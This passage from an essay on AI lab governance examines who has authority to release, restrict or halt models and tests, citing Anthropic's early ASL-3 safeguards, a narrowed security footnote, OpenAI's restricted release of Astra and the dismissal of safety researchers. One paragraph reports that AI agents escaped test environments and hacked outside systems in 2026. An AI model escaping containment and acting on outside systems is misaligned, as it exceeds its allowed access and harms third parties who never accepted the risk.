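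Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but had warned that its next models might. It said that acting early let it test and improve the safeguards before it depended on them.

The formal right to decide lay within the company. Anthropic attributes the decision to "we" in its explanation, so it is unclear who signed off and whether anyone at the company argued for waiting. The test results didn't settle the question, and the people who decided treated this uncertainty as a reason for more protection. If the insurer did the same, it would keep a second reviewer on household claims until it could show that the assistant's errors were rare enough to do without one.

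Anthropic showed caution by launching Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but this was an easy test of the arrangement because the company didn't have to give up the release. A harder test would have been a model that Anthropic wanted to sell but couldn't yet protect to the ASL-3 standard. Waiting for the safeguards would have cost the company months of revenue, and someone with the authority to refuse the release would have had to use it.

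Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it. On May 14, 2025, it changed a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the model. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a government's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, since employees with legitimate access are very difficult to guard against, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to give it full credit for meeting a standard it narrowed just before having to meet it.

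Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* makes a similar complaint about an older promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised that, before it trained any ASL-3 model, it would define the thresholds for the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give early warning of them. Its later policy contained general thresholds but not the detailed tests. Obsolete asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

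An Anthropic spokesperson disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, pointing out that the board has to approve changes. That fairly explains who may change the policy, but it doesn't really address Obsolete's concern, because the company and its board can follow the procedure without the public noticing what they changed.

### Restricted releases and escaped agents in 2026

OpenAI's plan to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a few testers at first is a clearer case of a lab holding something back. The chief executive or a designee had the formal right to decide, and whoever decided would have known that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

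Anthropic made a related choice in the spring, when its new model Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. thezvi notes that Anthropic worked with leading cybersecurity companies to fix them, which helped defenders and showed what the model could do.

The two decisions show that the labs can restrict a dangerous capability when their leaders want to, but not that anyone could make them do it. Caution about hacking also serves a lab's own interests, because a lab whose model helped criminals attack hospitals would face lawsuits and probably new laws. Neither case shows whether an executive wanted a wider release and somebody else prevented it.

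The rules on deployment don't fully cover who can authorize or stop a test. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. It is apparently not public who authorized those tests or who could have stopped them. This matters because the owners of the other systems had no say in the risk.

Approving the insurer's test of its assistant on 2,000 closed claims is a minor decision, because nobody loses money if the assistant gets them wrong. But a test of an agent that might reach outside systems can harm people before anyone has decided to deploy the model. Whoever approves that test accepts a risk on behalf of outsiders, so a lab should probably treat the approval as risk acceptance and name the person who decides.

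The published rules only partly establish who can approve or stop a test. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts identifies who could stop a similar test, but not who should approve one. At Anthropic, it isn't clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve running a test.

The power to stop a test also depends on whether employees feel safe using it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns and from working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). This is their side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But employees can become more careful about objecting without knowing who was right, and an engineer with 30 minutes to decide whether to interrupt an important experiment may hesitate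 because of the dismissals.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The India test became public because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was prepared to lose a lot of money. When he left, the company's standard paperwork barred departing employees from criticizing it, and those who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $1.7 million at risk, Roose reports. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's shares and wouldn't do so, and it promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. It also said staff could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

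The details of Altman's dismissal came out because a wealthy competitor sued, and Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 became public because Anthropic announced it. Insiders and litigants mostly reveal failures, while companies mostly reveal successes. An ordinary disagreement that the right person settled quietly may never become known outside the company.

If outsiders are more likely to hear about failures than successes, the known cases can badly misrepresent how often the rules hold. Suppose the labs had 100 contested decisions, and the person with the formal right prevailed in 80. If outsiders heard about 2 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, then 10 of the 12 known cases would be failures. An observer might conclude that the rules fail more than 80% of the time, when the actual rate is 20%.

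For the same reason, the cases can't show that Anthropic's arrangement works better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's worst disputes took place several years ago, and a court made it produce its internal messages. Anthropic hasn't had its decisions examined this way, so its record may look better partly because outsiders have seen less of it. OpenAI isn't necessarily the weakest lab either. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this a "speculative opinion".

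Even a few cases show that a product team can go ahead without a safety board's review and get the board's approval later, as happened in the India test. They also show that directors can use an undisputed right and still lose the dispute within days, as happened in November 2023. Anyone who claims that a written rule is enough to prevent these outcomes has to explain why it would work better next time.

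The labs could disclose more about contested decisions without revealing much about their models. Each could publish how many releases its safety reviewers had advised against in the past year, how many of those it then delayed or changed, and how often an executive overruled the advice. US agencies already publish a similar count of their waivers. A lab that reported no disagreements could still be unsafe, since its reviewers might have stopped objecting.
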